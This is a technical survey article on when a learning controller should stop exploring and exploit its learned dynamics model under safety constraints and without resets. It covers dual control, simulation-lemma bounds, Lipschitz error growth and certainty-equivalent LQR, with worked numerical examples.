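# When an agent should stop exploring and exploit a learned model under safety constraints

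## The decision and its setting

When an agent controls a system with unknown dynamics (the rule by which the system moves from one state to the next), each action brings an immediate reward and a measurement that may improve the agent's model of the system and so its later actions. Earning reward and improving the model can conflict, because the action with the highest expected reward under the current model may be a poor experiment. Control theorists have studied this conflict since 1960 as dual control. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards of its own actions, it is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off. The conflict is harder to resolve under safety limits, since a careless experiment can wreck the system, and without a reset, since the agent must continue from whatever state its experiment leads to.

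*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the setting with a drone that must avoid obstacles and pass through a gate. Its controller starts without an accurate model of the aerodynamics, and the drone cannot be reset for a second try. Early in the flight, the model allows a wide range of possible paths for any given plan, so the drone plans conservatively. As flight data come in, the range narrows and the drone's path approaches the one it would take if the controller knew the dynamics exactly.

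A drone can also gather such data on purpose. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) simulate a quadrotor that may leave its safe route for an informative manoeuvre and must then rejoin it. The manoeuvre's excess cost is the cost of the informative stretch minus the cost of the safe stretch it replaces. The quadrotor may fly the manoeuvre only if the cost so far, the cost of finishing on the safe route and the excess cost add up to no more than a budget the designer sets in advance.

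A budget of this kind limits exploration but doesn't determine whether the information gained is worth it. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* that most dual-control methods add a weighted exploration term to the mission cost without formally determining when exploration benefits the mission. The term can then keep encouraging the agent to reduce uncertainty after doing so has stopped improving performance.

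The missing test is a comparison between the cost of the next measurement and the loss it removes over the time that remains. Write $g_n$ for the reward the agent loses per time step when it acts on the model it has after $n$ updates, $c_n$ for the reward that the next experiment costs, and $T-k$ for the number of steps left at step $k$ of a run of length $T$. The experiment pays for itself if

$$c_n < (T-k)\,(g_n - g_{n+1}).$$

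Suppose a test manoeuvre takes the drone five seconds, and the better drag estimate then saves a tenth of a second at every gate. The manoeuvre is worth flying only if more than 50 gates remain. But the agent knows neither $g_n$ nor $g_{n+1}$, because both depend on the true dynamics, and the second also depends on a measurement it has not yet made. The remaining time also affects how computed controllers behave. In one simulated example in *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem* (2019), the controller appears to stop exploring after about 20 time steps and exploit for the rest of the run.

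### Terms and notation

The state $x_k$ describes the system at time step $k$; for a drone it might hold position, velocity and attitude. The action $u_k$, which control engineers call the input, is what the agent chooses at that step, such as the thrust of each rotor. The dynamics $f^\star$ give the next state from the present state and action, and the noise $\eta_k$ is the random disturbance on top, a gust of wind for example:

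$$x_{k+1} = f^\star(x_k, u_k) + \eta_k .$$

The agent observes the states and knows its own actions, but it does not know $f^\star$.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each state. The reward $r(x,u)$ scores a single step, and the planning horizon $H$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $x$ under dynamics $f$, the expected reward over the horizon is

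$$J(x, f; \pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r(x_h, u_h)\Big], \qquad x_0 = x .$$

Prajapat and colleagues have the agent plan $H$ steps ahead, carry out part of the plan, and then replan from the state it has reached. This is called model predictive control. Much of the control literature minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, which only changes the sign of the objective.

The learned model $\hat f_n$ is the agent's estimate of $f^\star$ after $n$ updates. Under certainty equivalence, the agent picks the policy that maximises $J(x, \hat f_n; \pi)$, as if the estimate were correct. The agent exploits when it chooses actions for the reward the current model predicts, and explores when it chooses them for the information they will yield. One action can serve both purposes, though how often it does depends on the system. In the standard case of linear dynamics and a quadratic cost,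 running a near-optimal controller does not yield enough information to identify the dynamics and compute the optimal controller (*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, 2026).

Regret and sample complexity are two measures of how efficiently an agent learns. Both are based on the suboptimality gap, the reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy the benchmark allows. Regret is the sum of this loss over all time steps, including exploration. Sample complexity is the number of measurements the agent needs to bring the gap below a target level with a stated probability. The two measures can rank the same agents differently. An agent that starts with violent but very informative manoeuvres may need few measurements and still accumulate a large regret. An agent that learns only as a by-product of pursuing reward may keep its regret low for a long time but reach the target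 level late or never.

### One run without resets

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume episodes, in which the agent acts for a fixed number of steps or until some condition ends the attempt, then restarts from an initial state. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, in *NEORL*, explain that these resets keep the system from diverging, hold exploration close to the states that matter for the task, and take the agent out of regions with little reward. A reset is usually straightforward in a simulator, but on a real machine a person typically has to carry it out.

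In non-episodic learning, the agent learns from one continuous trajectory and can return to an earlier state only by steering there. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the exploration–exploitation trade-off is most severe in this setting. With episodes, fairly simple rules can work well, such as adding a bonus for uncertain options or acting optimally for one model drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs. These rules do not account for how an action will change those beliefs. In a single ongoing trial, the agent cannot count on returning to known states and has to limit its experiments to avoid disaster.

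Regret also needs a different benchmark, because there is no fresh start from which to compare two policies. Sukhija and colleagues compare each step with the long-run average of the best policy. In terms of reward, with $\bar r^\star$ for that average,

$$R_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r^\star - r(x_k, u_k)\big].$$

If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. $R_T$ includes the loss from a bad experiment and from its consequences, since every step the agent takes to recover from a poor state adds to the sum.

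For general nonlinear systems, such a long-run average may not exist, so Sukhija and colleagues assume that every policy they consider keeps a certain measure of the system's energy bounded on average. They argue that this assumption is mild for engineered systems because actuators have physical limits, and when actions are bounded, it is enough for a single policy to have the property. Bounded energy stops the state from running off to infinity, but it does not prevent collisions, since a drone can hit a post even at low energy.

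### Two kinds of constraint

A state-wise constraint is a limit that must hold at every time step. In the notation above, with $\mathcal X$ for the permitted states and $\mathcal U$ for the permitted actions,

$$x_k \in \mathcal X, \quad u_k \in \mathcal U \quad \text{for all } k .$$

Much of the reinforcement learning literature uses a weaker requirement, a limit on expected total cost, in a framework called the constrained Markov decision process. The agent incurs a cost for each violation, and the total per run, averaged over many runs, must not exceed a threshold. If the threshold allows an average of 0.01 collisions per flight, a drone that hits a post in one flight out of a hundred complies. The same drone violates a state-wise constraint, because a single collision is enough to break it.

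State-wise safety can still be probabilistic when the dynamics are unknown. Prajapat and colleagues require the constraints to hold throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a $\delta$ chosen by the designer. This allows for the chance that the true dynamics lie outside the confidence set, which is the set of models that the data have not ruled out. Naveed and colleagues (2026) offer a deterministic and a probabilistic version. The deterministic version requires safety for every parameter value still possible and every disturbance within a known bound. The probabilistic version draws parameters and disturbances from those ranges, assuming a uniform distribution, and allows a prescribed failure rate, so its guarantee holds relative to that distribution.

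Another issue is when safety has to hold. Prajapat and colleagues note that methods built on constrained Markov decision processes typically ensure safety only for the final policy. That is enough if all the training happens in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but not if a drone has to learn while flying its mission. Other methods stay safe while they learn, but many rely on resets between trials. Without resets, the agent must always keep a way back to states it knows to be safe.

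### Dual control

*Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced a controller whose actions serve two purposes, and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal one. *Dual control theory. II* (Feldbaum, 1960) derived the general form of the optimal algorithm. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described combining directive actions, which bring the system to the required state, with trial actions "of a cognitive nature".

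By 1960, the stopping problem had an exact, general solution in principle, using Bayesian methods. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the unknown parts of $f^\star$ and updates it after every measurement. It plans over an enlarged state that combines the physical state with its own beliefs. This method needs no separate exploration bonus or tuned weight, because the value of information is exactly how much it improves later actions. The optimal plan leaves out any further experiment that is expected to lose more than it gains.

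A system with one number for its state shows how the answer works and why agents cannot use it. Klenske and Hennig take $x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + \eta_k$, where the agent wants to drive the state to zero, knows $a$, and believes that the gain $b$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. If effort costs nothing, certainty equivalence gives the action $u = -a x/m$. A cautious controller minimises the expected squared state one step ahead, which gives

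$$u = -\frac{a\,m\,x}{m^2 + s^2}.$$

With noise of variance $q$, the next measurement shrinks the variance of the gain to

$$s_{\text{new}}^2 = \frac{s^2 q}{u^2 s^2 + q},$$

so a larger action teaches more. Let $a$, $x$, $m$ and $q$ all equal 1 and let $s^2$ be 9. Certainty equivalence applies $-1$. The expected squared state is then 9, noise aside, and the variance of the gain falls from 9 to 0.9. The cautious controller applies $-0.1$, which brings the expected squared state down to 0.9 and leaves the variance at about 8.3. Caution thus buys a tenfold better next step at the price of learning almost nothing. The more uncertain the gain, the smaller the cautious action and the less it reveals, until the controller neither acts nor learns. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

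Certainty equivalence learned a good deal in that example, but only by accident. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, constructed a case in which it learns nothing. Their system runs for two steps, and a constant push drives it away from its target. The unknown gain has mean zero, so even the direction of an action's effect is uncertain. Certainty equivalence treats the gain as zero, which would make any action wasted effort, so it applies none. Its average cost over 10,000 simulated runs was 24.10. A controller that accounted for the value of future information applied an action of 2.40 in the first step and had a cost of 18.70. The best first action, found by brute-force simulation, was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60.

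In their six other cases, caution outweighed probing, and in the first of these a purely cautious rule came within 0.01 of the optimum. They attribute this result to the short horizon. That agrees with the inequality above, because with one step left after the experiment, the information gained has little time to make up for the loss from obtaining it.

Klenske and Hennig show that the expected cost has no closed form even with two steps, because the second action depends on the belief that the first one produces and is therefore a ratio of polynomials in the unknown gain. Numerical methods also soon become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. In *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020), dynamic programming, the standard method of working backwards from the last step, matched an alternative approach in one or two dimensions. With three or more, it was either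 intractable or clearly worse because the grid had become too coarse. In three dimensions, its cost was 43.0, compared with 35.3 for the alternative.

Theory has also moved slowly. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) study the case in which each measurement is a linear function of the unknown parameters plus noise. An earlier exact theory covered only bounded costs and a bounded range of actions. To remove both limits, they replace the Gaussian random term in the belief update with one that has the same mean and variance but takes countably many values. They leave open how far the optimal policy for this substitute problem is from the optimal policy for the original.

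Practitioners have therefore relied on approximations. Wittenmark (2002) explains in *Adaptive dual control* that many of these start from a cautious controller and add active probing, for instance through a term in the objective that reflects the quality of the parameter estimates. Somebody must then again tune a weight and decide when exploration is worthwhile.

Without the exact solution, the problem splits into three separate questions. How accurate must the learned model be for a policy based on it to come within a target distance of the best policy? What rule can the agent compute from its own data to decide when to stop exploring? If every experiment must be safe and the agent has only one run, how do these limits affect the data it can collect, the policies it can ever reach, and how much it must give up to learn?

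## How model error becomes lost performance

An agent that plans with an inaccurate model can go wrong in two ways. It may underrate the best policy, and it may overrate the policy it chooses instead. Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy under the true dynamics and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the learned model $\hat f$, both from the same starting state. The suboptimality gap of $\hat\pi$ is then a sum of three differences:

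$$
\begin{aligned}
J(f^\star;\pi^\star)-J(f^\star;\hat\pi) ={}& \big[J(f^\star;\pi^\star)-J(\hat f;\pi^\star)\big]+\big[J(\hat f;\pi^\star)-J(\hat f;\hat\pi)\big]\\
&+\big[J(\hat f;\hat\pi)-J(f^\star;\hat\pi)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle difference is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat f$. Each of the other two is the evaluation error of a single policy, which is the difference between its reward under the true dynamics and its reward under the model. The gap is therefore at most twice the largest evaluation error. How fast the evaluation error grows with plan length depends on the kind of system.

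### Finite decision processes

A finite Markov decision process has a limited number of states and actions, and its dynamics are a table of probabilities for the next state. Let $d$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If an action leads to state A with probability 0.7 and to state B with probability 0.3, and the model has 0.6 and 0.4, the misplaced share is 0.1. Suppose also that the agent knows the reward function and that each step pays between 0 and 1. The simulation lemma then bounds the evaluation error of every policy over $H$ steps:

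$$\big|J(f^\star;\pi)-J(\hat f;\pi)\big|\;\le\; d\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The proof works backwards from the last step. Let $D_h$ be the largest difference, over all states, between the true and the predicted reward from step $h$ to the end. After step $h$, the agent can still earn between 0 and $H-h-1$. Moving a share $d$ of the probability from the best next state to the worst therefore changes the expected reward by at most $d(H-h-1)$. The predicted reward from the next state onwards may also be wrong, by at most $D_{h+1}$. Together,

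$$D_h\le d\,(H-h-1)+D_{h+1},\qquad D_H=0,$$

and adding up all the steps gives the lemma. The square of the horizon appears because the model can err at each of $H$ steps, and each error can spoil the reward of all the steps after it. An error in the reward function does less harm, since it affects only the step at which it occurs and so adds up in proportion to $H$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast between the two kinds of error.

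With the factor of two for planning, the gap stays below a target $\varepsilon$ if

$$d\le\frac{\varepsilon}{H(H-1)}.$$

The maximum total reward in a 50-step task is 50. To lose no more than 1 of that, or 2 per cent, the agent needs $d$ below about 0.0004. In a 10-step task, $d$ can be about 0.002 for the same percentage loss.

The lemma goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, who stated it for the error $\alpha$ in each single transition probability. Their proof sets aside rare transitions, those with a probability below some $\beta$. With $N$ states, a run of $H$ steps crosses a rare transition with probability at most $\beta N H$, so such runs contribute little to the expected reward. On all other transitions, an absolute error of $\alpha$ is a relative error of at most $\alpha/\beta$, and the probability of a whole path is then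 off by a factor of at most $(1+\alpha/\beta)^H$. They balance the two parts by setting $\beta=\sqrt\alpha$. This makes the required accuracy a square, of order

$$\alpha\approx\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{N H G}\Big)^2,$$

where $G$ is the largest possible return. Estimating a probability to within $\alpha$ takes on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ observations, so the number of visits each state needs grows with the fourth power of $NHG/\varepsilon$. Halving the target gap multiplies the visits by 16. In the later version of the lemma with $d$, halving the gap requires half the error, which takes only about four times the data.

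Even the later version overstates large errors. The recursion charges the model for a fresh share $d$ at every step, as if the probability that went astray earlier could go astray again. After enough steps the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the true and the predicted distribution of states instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-d$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-d)^h$ remains after $h$ steps. Only the part outside the overlap can earn the wrong reward, and the evaluation error is at most

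$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\big(1-(1-d)^h\big)=H-\frac{1-(1-d)^H}{d}.$$

For $H=50$ and $d=0.1$, the newer bound gives about 40, while the older bound gives 122.5, more than twice the reward available. For $d=0.01$, the bounds are close, at 10.5 and 12.25. The improvement therefore helps little when an agent needs a small gap, and Lobel and Parr prove that the older bound is the best linear approximation when the error is small.

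They also use a two-state example to show that no tighter bound on the evaluation error exists. In the real system, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it moves with probability $d$ at each step into a state with no reward and no exit. The model's predicted reward differs from the true expected reward by exactly the bound. This proof applies to evaluating a fixed policy and doesn't establish whether the doubled bound for planning is equally tight.

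*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers from this result that better guarantees require a different learning objective, because a sharper analysis of the lemma cannot improve them. That inference is sound if the model's errors can take any form, but many of the errors average out when the model is learned from independent random samples.

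Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, show how much difference this makes. Their agent may request a random next state for any state and action it likes. It takes the observed frequencies as its model and plans by certainty equivalence. Rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ with each step into the future, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the horizon. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples the agent needs for each state and action is

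$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

This expression depends on the number of states only through a logarithm. For $\gamma=0.9$, where the total return is at most 10, and a target gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 100,000 samples per state and action, even if the process has a billion states. If an action can lead to any of those states with equal probability, the estimated model gives almost all of them probability zero, so $d$ is close to 1 and the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee. The policy is still close to optimal because planning uses only the average value of the next state, which 100,000 random samples estimate well.

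The simulation lemma's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small gap. But an agent on a single run cannot take full advantage of this, because it cannot request samples from states of its choice.

### Nonlinear systems

The state of a drone or a car is a list of continuous quantities, so the model error can be measured as a distance, such as the distance in centimetres between the predicted and the actual next position. The later effect of this error depends on whether the system magnifies it. Under a given policy, let the Lipschitz constant $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can magnify the distance between two states, and let the model error be at most $w$ at every step.

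Run the true system and the model from the same state with the same policy and the same noise, and let $e_h$ be the distance between the two after $h$ steps. The next step magnifies this distance by at most $L$, and the model adds an error of its own:

$$e_{h+1}\le L\,e_h+w .$$

Starting from $e_0=0$, this gives

$$e_h\le w\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1})=w\,\frac{L^h-1}{L-1}\quad(L\ne1).$$

Prajapat and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuity for the drone and racing tasks they study, and their analysis contains the same sum of powers of $L$. Lobel and Parr note that Asadi and colleagues arrived at a similar sum of compounding errors in 2018.

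To convert distance into a difference in reward, let $L_r$ be the largest change in reward per unit change in the state, including the effect of any resulting change in the policy's action. The evaluation error is then at most $L_r$ times the sum of $e_h$ over the steps of the plan.

| $L$ | State error after 10 steps | State error after 50 steps | Evaluation error, 10-step plan | Evaluation error, 50-step plan |
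|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 $w$ | 9.9 $w$ | 35 $L_r w$ | 401 $L_r w$ |
| 1.0 | 10 $w$ | 50 $w$ | 45 $L_r w$ | 1,225 $L_r w$ |
| 1.1 | 15.9 $w$ | 1,164 $w$ | 59 $L_r w$ | 11,139 $L_r w$ |

Over 10 steps, the errors of the three systems differ by less than a factor of three. Over 50 steps, a model error of 1 centimetre per step can put the predicted position off by 10 centimetres if $L=0.9$, and by more than 11 metres if $L=1.1$. When $L$ is below 1, the effect of old errors shrinks with each step, so the state error never exceeds $w/(1-L)$ and the evaluation error grows only in proportion to the horizon. At $L=1$, the evaluation error is $L_r w\,H(H-1)/2$, the same function of the horizon as in the simulation lemma. When $L$ is above 1, the evaluation error grows exponentially with the horizon.

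The accuracy needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ follows by inversion:

$$w\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2L_r\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}(1+L+\dots+L^{h-1})}.$$

For a 50-step plan with $L_r=1$ and a target gap of 1, the agent needs a model error below 0.00125 if $L=0.9$, and below 0.000045 if $L=1.1$. This small difference in stability makes the accuracy requirement almost 30 times stricter. Planning over a shorter horizon relaxes the requirement, but the agent then ignores later consequences.

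In practice, the agent rarely knows $L$. Prajapat and colleagues note that $L$ is at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)$, where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and $L_\pi$ that of the policy. This bound can be very pessimistic, because it adds the effects of the state and the action even when the policy uses the action to cancel the effect of the state. For example, in the system $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$ with the policy $u_k=-0.618\,x_k$, each step multiplies the distance between two states by 0.382. Prajapat and colleagues measure distance by the largest single component, which makes $L_f$ equal to 2 and the bound about 3.2. An agent that relied on this bound would conclude that errors grow rapidly, when they actually shrink.

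The derivation above requires $w$ at the states the model predicts, but the agent collects data at the states it actually visits. If the confidence width changes by at most $L_w$ per unit of distance, the error at a predicted state is at most the width at the actual state plus $L_w e_h$. The growth factor per step then rises from $L$ to $L+L_w$. For a system with $L=0.95$ and $L_w=0.1$, this factor would be $1.05$, so the error bound would grow exponentially.

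Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, obtain a bound that grows only polynomially with the horizon, and they don't assume smooth dynamics at all. They assume that every step adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each component of the state. For non-negative costs and any policy $\pi$, with $J$ now standing for total expected cost, they prove

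$$J(f^\star;\pi)-J(\hat f;\pi)\le\sqrt{H\,V}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\min\Big\{\frac{\|f^\star(x_h,u_h)-\hat f(x_h,u_h)\|^2}{\sigma^2},\,1\Big\}}.$$

Here $V$ is the expected square of the total cost under $\pi$ in the true system. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, $V$ is at most $H^2$. If the model error is also at most $w$, the bound is at most $H^2w/\sigma$.

The exponential disappears because noise blurs the next state. The true dynamics and the model each predict a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the centres of the two curves are at most $w$ apart. If $w$ is a hundredth of $\sigma$, the curves differ in about 0.4 per cent of their probability. The simulation lemma then applies, with $d$ roughly equal to $0.4\,w/\sigma$. The Lipschitz bound depends on the distance between two trajectories, which can grow without limit, but Kakade and colleagues use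 the probability that the two can be told apart, which cannot exceed 1. The performance lost to a mismatch is also limited.

With $L_r = \sigma = 1$ and $L = 1.1$, the Lipschitz bound rises from about 11,000 $w$ for a 50-step plan to 1.4 million $w$ for a 100-step plan, while the bound of Kakade and colleagues rises from 2,500 $w$ to 10,000 $w$. With $L = 0.9$ instead, the Lipschitz bound is smaller than theirs at both horizons.

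The polynomial bound also covers systems for which no finite $L$ exists, such as a robot hand whose fingers suddenly touch an object. Kakade and colleagues simulated an arm and hand that had to pick up a ball with unknown physical properties. A variant of their algorithm succeeded within 10 attempts when it built its model from six physics simulators with randomised settings for the ball. It made no progress when generic features replaced the simulators.

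However, for a fixed model error, the bound becomes useless as the noise $\sigma$ goes to zero. This is less of a problem for a learning agent, because less noise also makes its estimates more accurate. The confidence set of Kakade and colleagues shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ largely cancels and their regret bound depends on it only logarithmically.

The condition on $V$ is more restrictive. If the cost grows with the state, an unstable policy can make $V$ grow exponentially with the horizon. Kakade and colleagues assume a common limit on $V$ for all the policies they consider, so they handle instability by assumption. They also work with episodes that restart from a given state. They suggest that extending their analysis to a single trajectory would need stronger assumptions about stability, and leave this to future work.

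### Linear systems with quadratic cost

In both settings so far, halving the model error halves the guaranteed gap. In linear systems with quadratic cost, it reduces the guaranteed gap by more than half. The dynamics are $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+\eta_k$, each step costs $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, and the agent minimises the average cost over an infinite run. The best policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u=K^\star x$. The agent knows $Q$ and $R$ but has only estimates of $A$ and $B$.

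Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that if both estimates are within $\Delta$ of the truth, and $\Delta$ is small enough, certainty equivalence has a gap of at most

$$J(\hat K)-J(K^\star)\le C\,\Delta^2,$$

where $C$ depends on the system and $\hat K$ is the controller designed for the estimates. They derive it in three steps:

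1. The agent finds the best controller by solving the Riccati equation. Its solution $P$ describes how costly each state is in the long run. An error of $\Delta$ in $A$ and $B$ changes $P$ by an amount of order $\Delta$.
2. The controller minimises a strongly convex function of the action, built from $A$, $B$, $R$ and $P$. A small change in such a function moves its minimum by a proportional amount, so $\hat K$ is also within order $\Delta$ of $K^\star$.
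3. For any controller $K$ that stabilises the true system, an exact identity gives the extra cost:

$$J(K)-J(K^\star)=\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_K\,(K-K^\star)^\top(R+B^\top PB)(K-K^\star)\big),$$

where $P$ belongs to the true system and $\Sigma_K$ is the long-run covariance of the state under $K$.

The identity is second order in the controller error, with no linear term, because $K^\star$ is an unconstrained minimum. If a small change from $K^\star$ raised the cost in proportion to its size, the opposite change would lower it, and $K^\star$ would not be the minimum. This argument fails where a constraint blocks one of the two directions, so the loss there can be linear in the error.

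An example with one number for the state makes the identity easy to check. Let the next state be $ax+u$ plus noise of variance 1, let the cost be $x^2+u^2$, and let the true $a$ be 1. The Riccati equation reduces to

$$p^2-a^2p-1=0,$$

and the optimal action is $u=-kx$ with $k=ap/(1+p)$. For $a=1$, $p=1.618$ and $k=0.618$, and the optimal average cost equals $p$. A different gain $k$ multiplies the true state by $1-k$ at each step. The long-run variance of the state is then $1/(1-(1-k)^2)$, and the average cost is

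$$\frac{1+k^2}{1-(1-k)^2}.$$

An agent whose model has $a=1.1$ computes $p=1.774$ and a gain of $k=0.703$. Its cost on the true system is 1.639, about 0.021 above the optimum. With $a=1.2$, the gain is 0.794 and the cost is 1.702, about 0.084 above the optimum. Doubling the error in $a$ therefore quadruples the excess cost.

| Estimate of $a$ | Gain $k$ | True state multiplied by | Average cost | Gap |
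|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 10.257 | 8.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.538 | 0.462 | 1.640 | 0.022 |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 0.297 | 1.639 | 0.021 |
| 1.2 | 0.794 | 0.206 | 1.702 | 0.084 |
| 2.0 | 1.618 | −0.618 | 5.854 | 4.236 |
| 2.5 | 2.162 | −1.162 | unbounded | unbounded |

The example also shows how the factor of two at the start of this argument makes the bound loose. With $a=1.1$, the model predicts a cost of 1.774 for the agent's own controller and 1.800 for the optimal one, while their real costs are 1.639 and 1.618. The two evaluation errors are therefore 0.135 and 0.182, and their sum would allow a gap of 0.317, 15 times the actual one. But the model overstates both costs by a similar amount, so its comparison between the controllers is much more accurate than either prediction. The simulation lemma does not account for this cancellation because it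 bounds the size of each error and ignores its sign.

Finite decision processes don't offer the same advantage, because the agent cannot change its action by a small amount. A model error either leaves the chosen action unchanged, with no loss, or makes the agent switch to another action and lose the full difference in value between the two.

For small errors in the example, the gap is close to $2.1\,\Delta^2$. A target gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires an error of at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2.1}$, which is 0.07 for a gap of 0.01 and 0.007 for a gap of 0.0001. Estimation errors typically fall with the square root of the number of measurements, so a gap 100 times smaller takes 100 times as much data. If the gap were linear in the error, it would take 10,000 times as much, and further exploration would remain worthwhile for longer.

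Mania and colleagues extend the quadratic result to systems in which the agent sees only noisy measurements of part of the state. The agent then also needs good estimates of the measurement equation and of the filter that reconstructs the state. Neither bound contains a horizon, even though the run is infinite. Each instead has a factor that grows as the optimal controller takes longer to return the state to zero, much as $1/(1-L)$ does in the Lipschitz bound.

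The constants also depend on how well the agent can control the system. If one of two actuators has a small strength $b$, the sharper of the two bounds on the error in $P$ grows as $1/b^3$, so a weak actuator requires a far more accurate model.

### When the error is too large

The quadratic bound holds only for small errors. Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a robust controller that accounts for possible error in $A$ and $B$, and its guaranteed gap is linear in that error. In the comparison by Mania and colleagues, this linear bound holds for larger errors than the quadratic one and depends less strongly on the properties of the system. Dean and colleagues had seen the same trade-off in their experiments. Certainty equivalence needed a smaller error before it worked, but then it performed better than the robust controller.

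In the example with $a=1$, the bound for the robust design applies to errors up to about 0.076 and allows a gap of roughly 42 times the error, plus smaller terms. The general theorem of Mania and colleagues applies only to errors below about 0.0006, and its coefficient is 2.8 million, while the true one is 2.1. Its numbers are this loose because Mania and colleagues chose a short formula over a sharp one. The theorem is therefore reliable on how the gap scales with the error, but of little use for calculating how accurate a particular model must be. An agent that waited until its error met the theorem's condition would need more than 10,000 times as much data as it takes to get the gap down to 0.01.

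If the error is large enough, the controller no longer stabilises the system. In the example, this happens when the estimate of $a$ exceeds about 2.35. An agent that believes $a=2.5$ pushes so hard that at every step the state overshoots zero and ends up 16 per cent further away on the other side, while its model predicts that the state will shrink to about a third of its previous value. If the estimate is too low, the agent does too little. At 0.1 it hardly acts, because it expects the state to return to zero by itself, and at exactly 0 it does nothing while noise drives the state further and further away.

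No single error threshold is safe for every system. Mania and colleagues show this with $x_{k+1}=x_k+bu_k+\eta_k$, where $b$ is very small. If the agent estimates $b$ as zero, its actions have no effect in its model, and the Riccati equation has no solution. An estimate with the wrong sign is worse. If $b$ is 0.01 and the agent estimates it as −0.01, then with the same cost as before, each correction pushes the state further from zero. The state grows by about 1 per cent per step, although the estimate is off by only 0.02. In the example with unknown $a$, an error five times as large raised the cost by little more than 1 per cent.

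## Which parts of the model must be accurate

The bounds derived so far depend on the largest model error anywhere, so an agent that relies on them needs a model that is accurate everywhere. But the gap comes from the evaluation errors of only two policies, the best policy $\pi^\star$ and the agent's own choice $\hat\pi$. A model error at a state that neither policy reaches therefore adds nothing to the gap.

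An agent can aim for uniform accuracy, which keeps model error below a tolerance at every state and action, or for task-relevant accuracy, which keeps it small only where an error would lead to a worse decision. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 2. If its model predicts a reward of 5 or −100 for the second corridor, the robot still takes the first and loses nothing. If the model predicts 11, the robot takes the second corridor and gets 8 less reward. The model can be badly wrong about a region that no good policy visits, as long as the error does not lead the agent to go there.

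Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, give an example with one number for the state and twelve unknown coefficients:

$$x_{h+1}=a_1x_h+a_2u_h+\sum_{i=1}^{10}a_{i+2}\,\phi_i(x_h)+\eta_h,\qquad \phi_i(x)=\max\{1-100(x-c_i)^2,\,0\}.$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a bump that is zero more than 0.1 from its centre $c_i$. The cost is lowest when the state stays at $c_1$, where only $\phi_1$ is nonzero. The true coefficient of every bump is −3. If the model had +3 for the nine bumps other than $\phi_1$, the agent would hold the state at $c_1$ equally well.

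An agent that explored for the task easily found a near-optimal controller for this system, while two other ways of exploring failed to produce a good one. Random actions almost never brought the state to $c_1$, because getting there takes a particular sequence of actions. An agent that sought uniform accuracy planned its way to the bumps but spent most of its effort on the nine irrelevant ones.

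Random exploration does badly here partly because the bumps are exactly zero over most of the range. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) shows that it matters whether the dynamics are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. Such a function cannot be flat in one region and curved in another, so almost every state gives some information about every coefficient. Without this property, exploration that does not seek out informative states may fail to identify the system.

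A model can also be wrong in the region where the agent operates without causing harm. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) compares a system that returns to rest by itself, $\dot y=-y+u$, with a model of it that stays wherever it is, $\dot y=u$. Under the feedback $u=-Ky$, a disturbance decays at rate $K+1$ in the real system and at rate $K$ in the model. The real rate is 1 per cent higher than the predicted one for $K=100$, but three times as high for $K=0.5$. The accuracy an agent needs thus depends on the controller it will use as well as on the system.

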